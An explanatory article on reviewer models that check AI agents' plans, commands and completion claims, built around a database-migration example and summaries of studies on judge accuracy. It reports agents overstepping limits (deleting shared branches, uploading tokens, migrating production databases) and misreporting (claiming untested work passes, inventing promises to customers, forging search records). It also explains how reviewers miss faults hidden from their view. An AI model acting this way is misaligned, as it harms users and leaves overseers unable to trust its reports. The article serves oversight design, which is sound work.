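# Independent reviewer models for AI agent work: what they need to see and what they cannot check

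## What a reviewing model does in an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading what they return. It can use these tools to run commands, edit files and query databases, then report to its user at the end. A single request can set off hundreds of commands, more than most people will read with care, so developers have begun to add a reviewer. The reviewer is a separate model call used only to judge the agent's plan, next action or result. It gets its own instructions and input, but may use the same model as the agent or a different one.

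### The loop of command and observation

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt containing the user's request, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, and a short message giving the working directory and the user's command shell. The model replies with either a tool call or a final message to the user. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. The model never operates the computer directly, and all the information it gets about the machine during the run is text in its prompt.

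Suppose that a user asks a coding agent to add a "region" column to a company's customer table and to check that nothing breaks. The agent begins by looking at what is there. It lists the table's current columns, and it sees a test run that ends in "212 passed". Each of these outputs is an observation, something that a tool returned to the agent. The agent then writes a plan, which is its statement, before acting, of the steps it intends to take: "apply the migration to the test database, then confirm the test suite still passes". (A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database.) With the plan come two declared commands, the exact commands, arguments included, that the agent says it will run:

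- `alembic upgrade head`
- `pytest tests/unit -q`

Alembic is a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with a program's code. A project that uses it has a folder of migration scripts, each of which names the one before it. The command `alembic upgrade head` reads the database's current version from a small table in the database, then runs every script after that version, up to and including the newest (the "head"). In the example, the newest script adds the region column. According to Alembic's *Tutorial*, the database's address normally comes from a settings file, but developers can edit a script called `env.py` to take it from elsewhere. In this project, they have edited it to use DATABASE_URL, an environment variable (a named value that programs can read when they start).

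The other command calls pytest, a program that finds and runs a Python project's tests. When a directory follows the name, pytest runs the tests in that directory, here `tests/unit`. The `-q` option stands for "quiet" and shortens what pytest prints.

`DATABASE_URL` points to a staging database shared with other teams. Companies use staging databases to test releases without touching the live system. The tests that use the database are in `tests/integration`. These facts are part of the environment, which is everything outside the model that affects what a command does: files, settings, versions, permissions, connected systems and their current state. The agent has information about only a small part of this environment. Codex's opening description of the local environment gives only the working directory and the shell, so the agent has to discover most of the rest through its tools or work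 without it.

The transcript records the run's user messages, agent messages, commands and observations. At this point in the example it is short because the agent has run neither of its declared commands. Transcripts of long runs exceed the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Bolin describes how Codex then replaces the agent's input with a smaller set of items that represents the conversation so far. A full log kept by the harness can therefore contain observations that are no longer in the agent's prompt.

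Each turn ends with a message to the user, such as Bolin's example of an agent announcing that it has added a file. A completion claim is an agent's statement that it has done or checked some piece of work. The agent working on the migration has not yet made a completion claim about it. If it later writes that the column is in place and that the test suite passes, it will have made two, one about a change and one about a check.

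### Why a second model judges the agent

Agents can go wrong without any ill will. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of such cases and lists several in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations on a production database, which serves real users. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took more initiative than the user intended. It separates them from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one.

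The older safeguard is a person: Claude Code's manual mode stops before a command or a file edit and asks the user to approve it. People tire of this. According to usage figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The first figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The contrast is stronger evidence, since it suggests that people do push back when a dialogue gives them something to think about, although a plan also invites objections of taste that a single command does not. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, reports that fatigue also leads some users to switch the restrictions off altogether, and others to write standing rules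 that allow every command beginning with the word "python", and therefore anything a Python program can do.

Many systems have the agent check its own work, which is cheaper than using a tired person. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes coding agents that review their own proposed changes and assistants that decide whether their own actions are safe to run. But an agent brings to the check whatever it assumed during the work. *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives the example of an agent that has to stop cached data leaking from one customer to another. The agent edits the code, adds a test, runs the suite and declares the fix correct. If it has misunderstood the leak, it may well have tested for the wrong one too, and a second look in the same conversation starts from the same diagnosis. The slides give two more reasons to distrust such a check: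 models of one family share blind spots, and a helpful tone drifts towards approval. The slides offer arguments rather than measurements, but the point about diagnosis needs little measurement, because a test derived from a wrong assumption cannot expose that assumption.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue that optimising the main agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat a request for approval as one more obstacle. A reviewer has a narrower job, and developers can evaluate and improve it separately from the agent. An engineer at Anthropic, writing about long-running applications, found it far easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make the agent critical of its own output. The engineer warns, however, that the evaluator is also a language model and inclined to be generous towards text that language models produce. Developers therefore still have to build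 scepticism into a separate reviewer.

They also have to decide what the reviewer reads. Its view is the part of the transcript and environment that it receives. The simplest arrangement has a compact formal description, from You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here *x* is the thing under judgment, *C* is the context supplied with it, *J* is the judging model and *ŷ* is its verdict. The model bases its verdict only on *x*, *C* and what it knows from training. In the example, *x* might be the plan and *C* the user's request. A wider context would add the declared commands, the list of columns and the earlier test result, and a still wider one would also include the value of DATABASE_URL. Some reviewers can collect more evidence before they answer, but they too start from context that somebody chose.

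### What the reviewer judges: a plan, an action or finished work

A plan review takes place before any of the planned steps run, when changing course is easiest because there is nothing to undo. The reviewer sees what the agent intends to do and what it observed while preparing the plan. The steps haven't run yet, so the reviewer has to predict their results.

A reviewer of single actions checks each tool call after the agent requests it and before it runs. OpenAI and Anthropic both build such a reviewer into their coding agents. It reviews a declared command, which is more definite than a sentence in a plan, but defining where one action ends takes some care. Anthropic counts a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewer has to judge the program as well as the short command that starts it. In the example, this kind of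 reviewer would decide on `alembic upgrade head` before receiving `pytest tests/unit -q` as a separate action.

Once the agent has stopped, a reviewer can judge the finished product, such as a set of changed files, and usually a transcript that ends with a claim of completion. The files may keep changing during the review, so the procedure in the UT Austin slides gives the reviewer a frozen copy of every changed line and read-only access to the rest of the repository. The transcript also may not match the product. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, uses "outcome" only for the final state of the environment. If an agent ends by telling a customer that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

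### What the reviewer has to answer

To answer "Will this work?", a reviewer has to predict or judge whether the steps will achieve what the user wants without damaging something else. This takes technical knowledge and facts about the system.

Whether an action is permitted depends on what the user authorised, so the same command can be acceptable in one conversation and not in another. Under Anthropic's strict rule for its own reviewer, an action that serves the user's goal may still be unauthorised, and anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. The command may work, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Conversely, Trębacz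 and colleagues have their reviewer approve nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly requested.

When a reviewer checks whether the agent did the work it reports, a record of the agent's actions helps more than programming skill does, because a well-written account of a test run reads much the same whether or not the run took place. The question arises even before the main work starts, since a plan may build on earlier steps that the agent says it has completed.

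Put to the running example, the questions take these forms:

| The reviewer judges | Will this work? | Is it permitted? | Was it done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Would these steps add the column and reveal any breakage? | Does the user's request cover these steps? | Did the earlier test run take place? |
| `alembic upgrade head`, about to run | Will the command add the column? | Does the request cover this change to this database? | Has the agent completed the steps that should come first? |
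| The finished work | Will the company's software keep working with the new column? | Did the agent stay within the request? | Does the column exist, and did the agent run the check it reports? |

A reviewer told only to "check this" has to guess which kind of review in the table to perform. If it replies with a one-word approval, the reader can't tell which kind it performed.

### Verdicts and how to count their errors

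In the simplest scheme, the reviewer either passes the work or flags it as faulty. Its errors are either false passes, where it approves faulty work, or false alarms, where it flags sound work.

A tester might show a reviewer ten agent runs on tasks like the column request, in random order. Five are sound, and the other five are copies of them, each with one fault planted by the tester. If the reviewer flags four of the faulty runs and one of the sound ones, it has made one false pass and one false alarm. Its recall, the share of faulty runs that it flags, is 4/5, or 80%. Some developers instead report the share missed. Anthropic uses "false-negative rate" for the fraction of dangerous actions that its reviewer lets through and "false positive rate" for the fraction of harmless actions that it blocks. Both would be 1/5 in this example.

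Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a reviewer that flagged all ten runs would reach 100% while raising five false alarms. The paired difference guards against this by taking how often the reviewer flags the faulty runs and subtracting how often it flags the same runs without the fault, in this case 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. A reviewer that flags everything or passes everything scores zero. Because the two versions of each run differ only in the fault, the paired difference separates the reviewer's response to the fault from its general tendency to flag runs.

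The evidence a reviewer can see often supports neither a pass nor a fail, and a third verdict, "not verified", covers those cases. Anthropic similarly advises developers to give a judging model an option such as "Unknown" so that it does not invent grounds for a verdict. If the reviewer in the count above had answered "not verified" for the one faulty run that it passed, the false pass would have disappeared, but recall would have stayed at 80% because the reviewer would still have flagged only four of the five faults. A reviewer that answered "not verified" for all ten runs would make no errors of either kind but would be useless, so a fair count has to include how often the reviewer withheld judgment.

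## Why a reviewer cannot detect a fault that its evidence does not show

Suppose the agent working on the customer table ends with the message "The region column is in place and the test suite passes." In one run, it wrote this after running the tests in both folders. In another, it ran only `tests/unit`, where no test uses the database. A reviewer that receives only the user's request and the final message gets the same text in both cases, so it cannot tell the runs apart. A larger model or a stricter prompt would not help.

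### From the view to the verdict

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) represents a reviewer's verdict as V(O(T)), where T is the agent's actual run and O(T) is the view of it that reaches the reviewer. O may drop steps, merge them or replace them with a summary. The work and the context in the earlier formula ŷ = J(x, C) are both part of O(T), because the reviewer reads both.

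Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same view may get a pass one time and a flag the next. Write q(o) for the probability that the reviewer flags a view o. Let T be a sound run and T′ the same run with a single fault in it. If the verdict depends on nothing except the view and chance, the reviewer flags the sound run with probability q(O(T)) and the faulty one with probability q(O(T′)). If the fault also leaves the view as it was, then

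O(T′) = O(T), and therefore q(O(T′)) = q(O(T)).

When a faulty run and a sound run produce the same evidence, the reviewer flags both equally often. It may flag them nearly always or almost never, depending on how readily it treats such evidence as a sign of a fault.

This limits the paired difference. Its expected value over a set of pairs is the average of q(O(T′)) − q(O(T)). A pair adds zero if the view is the same on both sides, and at most 1 otherwise. So if the faults change the view in only 40% of the pairs, the expected paired difference for a reviewer restricted to that view cannot exceed 40 percentage points, however capable the reviewer is. Recall has no such limit, because flagging indiscriminately also raises it.

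*KVMem* (2026), which describes a way to handle very long agent histories on a consumer graphics card, applies the same reasoning to summaries. If two histories have the same summary, a model that has only the summary cannot tell them apart.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an older version of this problem, in which human raters see only part of what an assistant does. In one example, the assistant installs software and can send error messages to `/dev/null`, which discards them on Unix systems. A rater who sees no error message cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or the installation failed and its error was discarded. The rating then depends on which of these the rater thinks is more likely. Similarly, when the evidence shown to a reviewing model is inconclusive, its verdict presumably depends on its assumptions about such agents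 and tasks.

### When the argument does not apply

A reviewer with its own tools can gather evidence beyond its initial view. It could list the table's columns or run the integration tests, and its verdict would then depend on more than O(T). But if everything it fetched counts as part of its view, the same argument applies to whatever it did not fetch.

Knowing the agent well only partly makes up for missing evidence. Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows exactly how an agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. Such an evaluator could correctly estimate the agent's average performance without watching it. But someone who knows that an agent skips the integration tests in a third of its runs cannot tell from that alone which runs skipped them.

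The other premise, that the fault leaves the reviewer's view unchanged, is often false in practice. A wrong step may cause a visible error later, or the agent may describe its work differently after the mistake. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured how much such traces reveal about a fault. They generated 312 runs of a workflow in which several components update one record and a final check compares the result with the task. In 216 of the runs, one component selected a reference to the wrong record, and the mistake took effect some steps later. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to diagnose the runs from either the full log or a reduced one.

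When logs were cut down to the fields that common monitoring formats record, the models still detected failed runs with an F1 of at least 99.5%. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Yet the models identified the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases, compared with 33.8 to 97.2% with the full log. Nearly all their answers gave the step where the damage became visible. Whether a log is sufficient therefore depends on the question the reviewer has to answer. The detection scores were also high largely because the final check caught the mismatch in every faulty run and left a failure in the log, a record that does not exist when an agent reports untested work as finished.

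Even a complete transcript does not prove that the work happened as recorded. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a test for agents that answer questions about videos, uses judging models to score the record of each agent's search. The paper acknowledges that someone who already knows the answer could write a record afterwards and include every required piece of evidence. A judge that reads only the records cannot reliably tell such a record from a genuine one.

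### A support desk with known faults

To measure how much a reviewer misses when it sees only part of the evidence, a tester has to know for certain which runs are faulty. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) makes this possible by simulating a support desk that handles refund requests, with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount or, if the customer isn't eligible, escalate the case. It may tell the customer only what the tools' outputs support. The tools do not enforce this procedure, so the refund tool, like a real payment system, will pay out even if nobody has checked that the order is eligible.

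A fixed script, not a language model, works through each case correctly. Another program then makes one change to the run and replays it on a fresh copy of the desk, so every output in the faulty run comes from the simulated tools. Mohammadi planted six kinds of fault this way, 50 of each, and added 100 clean runs, for a total of 400. Four of the six kinds leave every character of the reply to the customer unchanged. The set also included the original clean run for 251 of the 300 faulty runs.

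Mohammadi used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, as two judges. The reply-only judge received the customer's request and the agent's reply, with instructions to judge the reply and not to treat the missing steps as evidence of failure. The step judge received every thought, tool call and output, with instructions to check each step against the procedure. The table gives recall and, in brackets, the paired difference as a proportion, where +1.00 means 100 percentage points.

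| Fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
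| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The reply-only judge flagged the clean originals just as often as the faulty runs, so its recall of 74 or 76% is not evidence that it detected the faults. With randomness turned off, it gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation for both runs in all 151 pairs where the reply did not change. How often it flagged a run varied with the type of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer order. The two kinds of fault with high recall can occur only where a refund is due, so the recall figures depended on which cases Mohammadi's program had placed the faults in.

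The reply changed in 100 of the 251 pairs, so by the limit derived above, no reply-only judge could have scored above about +0.40 over the whole set. This judge scored +0.16.

Some testers report recall separately for faults that make the outcome wrong and faults that do not, which seems a reasonable precaution. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of those that left the outcome correct. These rates were only 39 and 5 percentage points higher than the rates for the clean originals, and the two kinds of fault that change the reply account for all of the difference.

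Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October with the same model and input but a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The paired difference was zero both times.

The step judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, got the same full view and instructions and flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but its paired difference was about zero because it flagged runs at about the same rate with or without a fault. It still named the planted step in 222 of its 297 detections, so it evidently used some information from the steps.

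Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and every run came from one simulated desk. A 2026 frontier model that saw only the replies would also score zero on average, because its input would be identical whether or not the fault was present. The other results, including the step judge's perfect score on four kinds of fault, may differ with other models or another desk.

Mohammadi's program fixed in advance the share of faults that left the reply unchanged, so its results cannot show how often real faults do so. Mohammadi therefore also had Qwen2.5 act as the agent in 60 cases. None of its replies matched the script's word for word. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the runs, all of them early stops, which tend to show in the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 runs, but also 18 of the 47 that the checker had passed. The step judge flagged 6 of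 the 13 and 4 of the 47. The seven faulty runs it missed all stopped after looking up the order and sent an answer that reads like a resolution. The step judge had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the program planted, so planted faults may overstate how well a judge detects real ones. The sample is small, and the checker cannot detect needless lookups or invented promises.

### What the judge sees and what it looks for

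The two Qwen judges had different instructions and also saw different evidence, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered. In October, after publishing predictions, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of instructions and evidence. On the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, the judge that saw only the reply had a paired difference of zero when told to judge the reply and −0.01 when told to check each step. The −0.01 comes from a single pair, in which the verdict changed although the input did not. The judge that saw every step had a paired difference of +0.69 when told to judge the reply and +1.00 when told to check each step.

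Telling the judge to check the steps therefore achieved nothing when it was not given the steps. Once it had them, it found most of the faults, even when it was instructed to report only what the reply gave it reason to report. It flagged all 100 refunds that went out without a check or for the wrong amount, 32 of the 50 invented product codes, and 6 of the 50 needless lookups. Every fault it missed had left the refund or escalation correct, and instructions about the reply give a judge little reason to report such faults.

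The invented promises show that a judge can miss a fault even when the evidence is in its prompt. The step judge's prompt contained the promise, every tool output and a rule that the reply may assert only what the outputs support, yet the judge flagged only 9 of the 50. In one run, the agent's reply ends with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool output mentions a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found no fault in any of them and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

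By a keyword count, the judge discussed the reply in 39 of the 41 cases it missed, and in at least 11 it named the invented promise and accepted it, so overlooking the reply does not explain most of these failures. Mohammadi used only four different sentences for the promises. The judge caught the one about a 10-euro voucher in all 8 cases but the other three in only 1 of 42, so the overall 18% detection rate depends heavily on how often the voucher sentence was used. The rule-based checker missed all 50 promises because none of its rules covers the reply. Checking a reply against the observations probably needs its own instruction or call, although Mohammadi did not test one.

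### The same runs with steps hidden

Sheshanarayana and Goli tested whether a judge that reaches the correct verdict from the full record keeps that verdict when part of the record is removed. They call this property Verification Transport. Their 2,203 cases came from four existing benchmarks, which cover the correctness of single steps, safety, the choice between two runs, and tasks where tool outputs contain planted instructions.

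Sheshanarayana and Goli presented each case in a full view and up to three reduced views. The first reduced view merged two or more tool calls and their results into a single high-level action. The second presented a block of steps as work the agent had delegated, without showing how the helper did it. The third removed an earlier part of the run but kept the last tool call and its result. In each reduced view, a marker replaced the missing steps. Sheshanarayana and Goli did not rerun anything, so the outcome and the correct answer stayed the same.

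Across seven models and four ways of judging, merging steps eliminated 31.0% of the correct verdicts, delegating them eliminated 30.9% and compacting them eliminated 20.3%. Compaction probably eliminated fewer because it keeps recent evidence. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but made 5.2% of the surviving correct verdicts incorrect.

Some of that recovery would have happened anyway. Sheshanarayana and Goli repeated the question with the same reduced view, using two of the models and two of the benchmarks, and recovered between 22.5 and 33.1% of the lost verdicts. Adding the order of the actions and the names of the tools, without arguments or outputs, recovered between 34.0 and 53.9%. The exact record recovered between 73.6 and 82.5%, so a list of the tools that ran is a poor substitute for what they returned. When the hidden share of a block rose from a quarter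 to three quarters, the share of verdicts lost rose in all four combinations of model and benchmark, in one of them from 24.3 to 31.4%.

These percentages cover only verdicts that were initially correct, and many verdicts were wrong. When Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, read the full records and judged them directly, its balanced accuracy (the share of correct verdicts, averaged over the possible answers) was between 56.9% and 76.5%, depending on the benchmark.

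The four judging methods failed in different ways. The middle columns below split the losses from merged steps into wrong verdicts and missing verdicts. The last column gives the share of faulty runs that a judge rejected in the full view but passed in a reduced one, across all three reduced views on two benchmarks.

| Way of judging | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Faulty runs now passed |
|---|---|---|---|
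| Direct verdict | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| Cites evidence, abstains if it is insufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| May request the hidden steps | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Audits the evidence-citing verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% |

Much of the difference between the direct and evidence-citing judges comes from their instructions. The direct judge's prompt defines when to pass or fail a run but has no instruction for a run whose decisive steps are missing from the record, so the judge almost always gives a verdict, even when the gap leads it to the wrong one. The evidence-citing judge must first decide whether the visible evidence is sufficient and abstain if it is not.

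When the direct judges reversed a verdict, they usually changed it from rejection to approval. They passed 41.3% of the faulty runs they had rejected before, but rejected only 6.6% of the sound runs they had accepted. This is probably because a rejection often depends on one or two bad steps, and the rest of the run looks ordinary without them.

A user who sees an abstention knows that the work still needs checking, but a false pass suggests that it doesn't. If wrong and missing verdicts count equally, the direct judge seems the most robust, because it lost 16.4% of its correct verdicts when steps were merged, compared with 34.5% for the evidence-citing judge. Sheshanarayana and Goli also warn that a lower rate of loss need not mean greater reliability.

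Auditing an earlier verdict without new evidence did more harm than good. When the reviewer had only a reduced view, the audit corrected 8.7% of the first judgments that were wrong or missing but spoiled 28.5% of those that were right. A second pass over the same text cannot supply the missing steps, so the view argument gives no reason to expect an improvement.

A rule that tells a judge to abstain works much better with some models than with others. Zhu and Pu built pairs of faulty runs in which the fault began at different steps but the judge's entire input was byte-for-byte identical. The evidence therefore could not show where the fault began, and the instructions told the models to say so in such cases. When the log was sparse, no model picked one step as the origin. When the log was rich in other details, Claude Opus 5 picked one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in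 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case.

Telling the models to rule out rival origins before answering brought Claude Opus 5 down to zero, GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.9% and GPT-5.5 to 38.9%, but changed nothing for the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol withhold an answer more often when there was enough evidence, in 34.0% of those cases, up from 24.3%. No model could distinguish identical inputs, but some were much better at recognising that they lacked the evidence. Irrelevant detail made this harder, so a long log that looks complete can mislead a reviewer more than a short one.

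### Summaries and delegated work

Sheshanarayana and Goli's judges could see a marker where steps were missing. But when a transcript grows too long, coding agents use a written summary, which reads as continuous text and may give no sign of what it leaves out. A reviewer that receives the agent's current prompt instead of the full log will get this summary.

*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that inspects several files and concludes that a certain function makes a test fail. A summary can keep this conclusion and drop the observations behind it. The agent may notice the loss only if a later check contradicts the conclusion. The loss affects a reviewer immediately, because it must judge whether the conclusion followed from the observations.

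Summaries can also add unsupported claims. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that after compaction, an agent cannot tell which entries came from the environment and which the summarising model inferred, and it treats both as facts. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. Those entries were not necessarily all false, since agents presumably follow their summaries in successful runs too, but the count suggests that a mistake in a summary can lead directly to a mistaken action. The paper proposes that a judging model compare each entry with the original tool outputs, while those are still available, and remove unsupported entries before the agent sees the summary.

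Delegation creates a similar gap between two agents. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a main agent tells a helper to find a GDP growth figure on the World Bank's website, but the helper cannot open the page because the site blocks bots. Unless the helper reports this, neither the main agent nor a reviewer of the main agent's transcript will know. Telling helpers to report failed retrievals brought only limited gains. Giving the reviewer the helper's own transcript would therefore be safer than relying on the helper's report.

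When a summary is unavoidable, its form can preserve some of what a reviewer needs. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent's summary instructions separate the actions it issued, the effects it observed and the completion claims still unresolved, and references to the original record stay available. Issuing a command to export a file is different evidence of progress from seeing the saved file. In the migration example, `alembic upgrade head` would be an issued action, and a later list of columns that includes "region" would be an observed effect. "The test suite passes" would remain an unresolved claim until the summary cited a test run that included `tests/integration`.

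## Why a plan cannot be judged without its commands and environment

An agent working on a customer table plans to "apply the migration to the test database, then confirm the test suite still passes". A reviewer that sees only this plan and the user's request will find little to object to, because the steps are in a sensible order and include a check. But whether the reviewer should approve the plan depends on the commands the agent will run, the environment they will run in, and what the agent has already observed there.

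### Three pairs of cases

The two cases in each pair below have the same request and plan, word for word. Everything else the reviewer sees is also the same, except for one item added to one of the cases. The other facts favour the plan.

| Item added to the view | Approve if | Flag if |
|---|---|---|
| Declared commands | The agent will run `pytest tests -q` | The agent will run `pytest tests/unit -q` |
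| Environment | `DATABASE_URL` points to a private copy | `DATABASE_URL` points to the shared staging database |
| Observations | The list of columns has no "region" | The list of columns already has "region" |

"The test suite" could refer to either test command, but only `pytest tests -q` includes the tests that use the database. The unit tests would pass even if the migration failed. Even a reviewer who knows where the database tests are may be unable to tell from the plan alone whether the agent will run them.

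Now suppose two cases differ only in their environment, and the agent has chosen the fuller test command in both. The agent calls its target "the test database" each time, but in one case other teams depend on that database. Adding a column there could break a colleague's import script that expects a fixed number of columns. The fuller test command adds to the risk because integration tests commonly write and delete records. A reviewer that saw only the commands might therefore ask for a change that increases the damage.

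The observations pair uses a private copy as its target and the fuller commands. If somebody has already added a "region" column by hand, Alembic's version table will not record it, so `alembic upgrade head` would still run the script, and the database would normally reject the duplicate column. The agent should first find out what the existing column is for.

A reviewer that cannot see the item that distinguishes two cases will flag both equally often, so it can do no better than chance at telling them apart. It can avoid a wrong verdict only by answering "not verified".

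Each pair changes one of the three items and holds the other two constant, so none of the items replaces another. The column list is itself a fact about the environment, so a reviewer with the complete current state would not need the agent's observation. But nobody can put a complete environment into a prompt. Developers select a few facts, and observations are facts that the agent has already collected. The reviewer also needs to see the command that produced each observation, because "212 passed" could describe both test folders or only one, and a list of columns describes whichever database the query reached.

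### How much a reviewer can infer from the text

A plan's wording is sometimes enough to expose a hidden problem. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write cooking plans for 100 recipes and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen that tracks properties such as contamination. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of the plans contained a latent failure, which lets every step run but spoils the result. In one example, a robot slices raw chicken and then uses the same unwashed board for salad vegetables, which makes the salad unsafe.

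Lu and colleagues then gave each model its own draft and a checklist that covered state tracking, food safety and missing steps. The share of plans with latent failures fell from 56% to 14% for GPT-5.4 and from 29% to 16% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 32% to 29% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models received no feedback from the kitchen, so those that improved most must have inferred the hidden state from the plan and general knowledge.

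A reviewer can reasonably infer the effects an action always has, such as raw chicken contaminating a cutting board, but somebody has to tell it about local settings. The value of `DATABASE_URL`, for example, differs from one machine to the next, so the reviewer can't work it out from general knowledge about databases.

### The sentence, the command and what runs

A step in a plan could be carried out by many different commands, and even a reviewer who sees the exact command cannot tell from it alone what will happen. For example, `alembic upgrade head` upgrades to whichever migration script is newest when Alembic runs, and the database address comes from whatever a variable outside the command is set to at that moment.

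The agent may also depart from an approved plan. In *Prefix Executability*, an Oracle study by Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), one model wrote a plan, a second checked it, and a third carried it out. The study scored only the tool calls that the third model made. After approval, that model could still deviate from the plan, stop early or issue an invalid call, which the study counted as an ordinary failure. An approved plan is therefore weak evidence about the calls that follow.

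Approval should apply only to the exact command the reviewer saw. The harness can store the approved command, including its arguments and working directory, and run only that. If the agent changes `tests` to `tests/unit`, the harness should ask for another review. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes this rule in a system that designs recommendation models. The system delivers only the exact version of a proposal that the reviewer approved, and later edits need a new review.

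The harness must also enforce the verdict. *VReAct* (2026) counts a check as verification only if the harness makes the verdict binding. If the verdict is only advice, the model that proposed the action can ignore it.

Comparing the approved text with the text about to run confirms only that they match. *VReAct* notes that a fixed rule misses any fault it wasn't written to catch. For example, a rule that blocks the production database's address would let the staging address through.

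### When the environment changes after the review

The same command can do something different an hour after its review. A colleague may add another migration script, so that `alembic upgrade head` now runs two scripts, one of them unreviewed. Another team may add the "region" column by hand, or somebody may point `DATABASE_URL` at a different database. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem. Comparing the command with the reviewed version does not reveal it, because the text is the same.

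The agent's own steps change the environment too. If a reviewer approves ten steps at once, it approves the tenth on the assumption that the first nine will leave the environment as expected. If a migration fails, for instance, there may no longer be a good reason to run the tests planned after it.

One remedy is to move facts from the environment into the command. The agent could declare this instead:

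`DATABASE_URL=postgresql://localhost/customers_test alembic upgrade 7c1e4a`

This sets the address for one command and replaces "head" with the identifier of a specific script. Scripts added later no longer change what the command runs, and changing the variable elsewhere has no effect. The reviewer can also see the target without asking. The command still doesn't specify what the database contains, so the harness should list the columns again just before the command runs.

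The review procedure in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) reuses a completed review only while its evidence remains unchanged. In the migration example, that evidence would include the column list, the pending scripts and the database address. The harness could record all three at the review and compare them again before execution. Another user could still change the database in the short interval between that check and execution. Preventing this completely would require locking the database or using a copy that nobody else can reach.

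### Five checks on a plan

Rezaeian and colleagues gave their verifier the user's goal, the plan, the tool descriptions and a compact summary of the starting state. They did not give it a reference solution or future observations. Each of the five items on its checklist needs somewhat different evidence.

Every step must use an available tool and give the required arguments in the right form. To check this, the reviewer needs the tool descriptions and something close to the declared command. Both commands in the migration example pass if Alembic and pytest are installed. The plan's sentence cannot fail this check because it contains no arguments.

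Every value used in a step must come from the user's prompt, the starting state or an earlier step. The verifier rejects a plan that uses a value before producing it, relies on an outdated value or reuses a value of the wrong type. For example, if the agent had to create a migration script, any command containing the script's identifier would have to come after that step.

In the plan, the agent must get any information it needs from the user or a lookup before using it. Here, the agent needs to know which database the user means by "the test database." *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes a procedure in which the agent asks the user about any unresolved choice with real consequences before starting work that depends on it.

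Some tools have preconditions, such as authorisation, an earlier update or an existing object. The migration needs a customer table, and changing a shared database may need consent from the other teams that use it. The reviewer can check for consent only if it sees both the requirement and the fact that the database is shared.

A planned change must be consistent with the visible state and the changes made by earlier steps. For example, a plan to add a "region" column fails this check if the column list already includes one.

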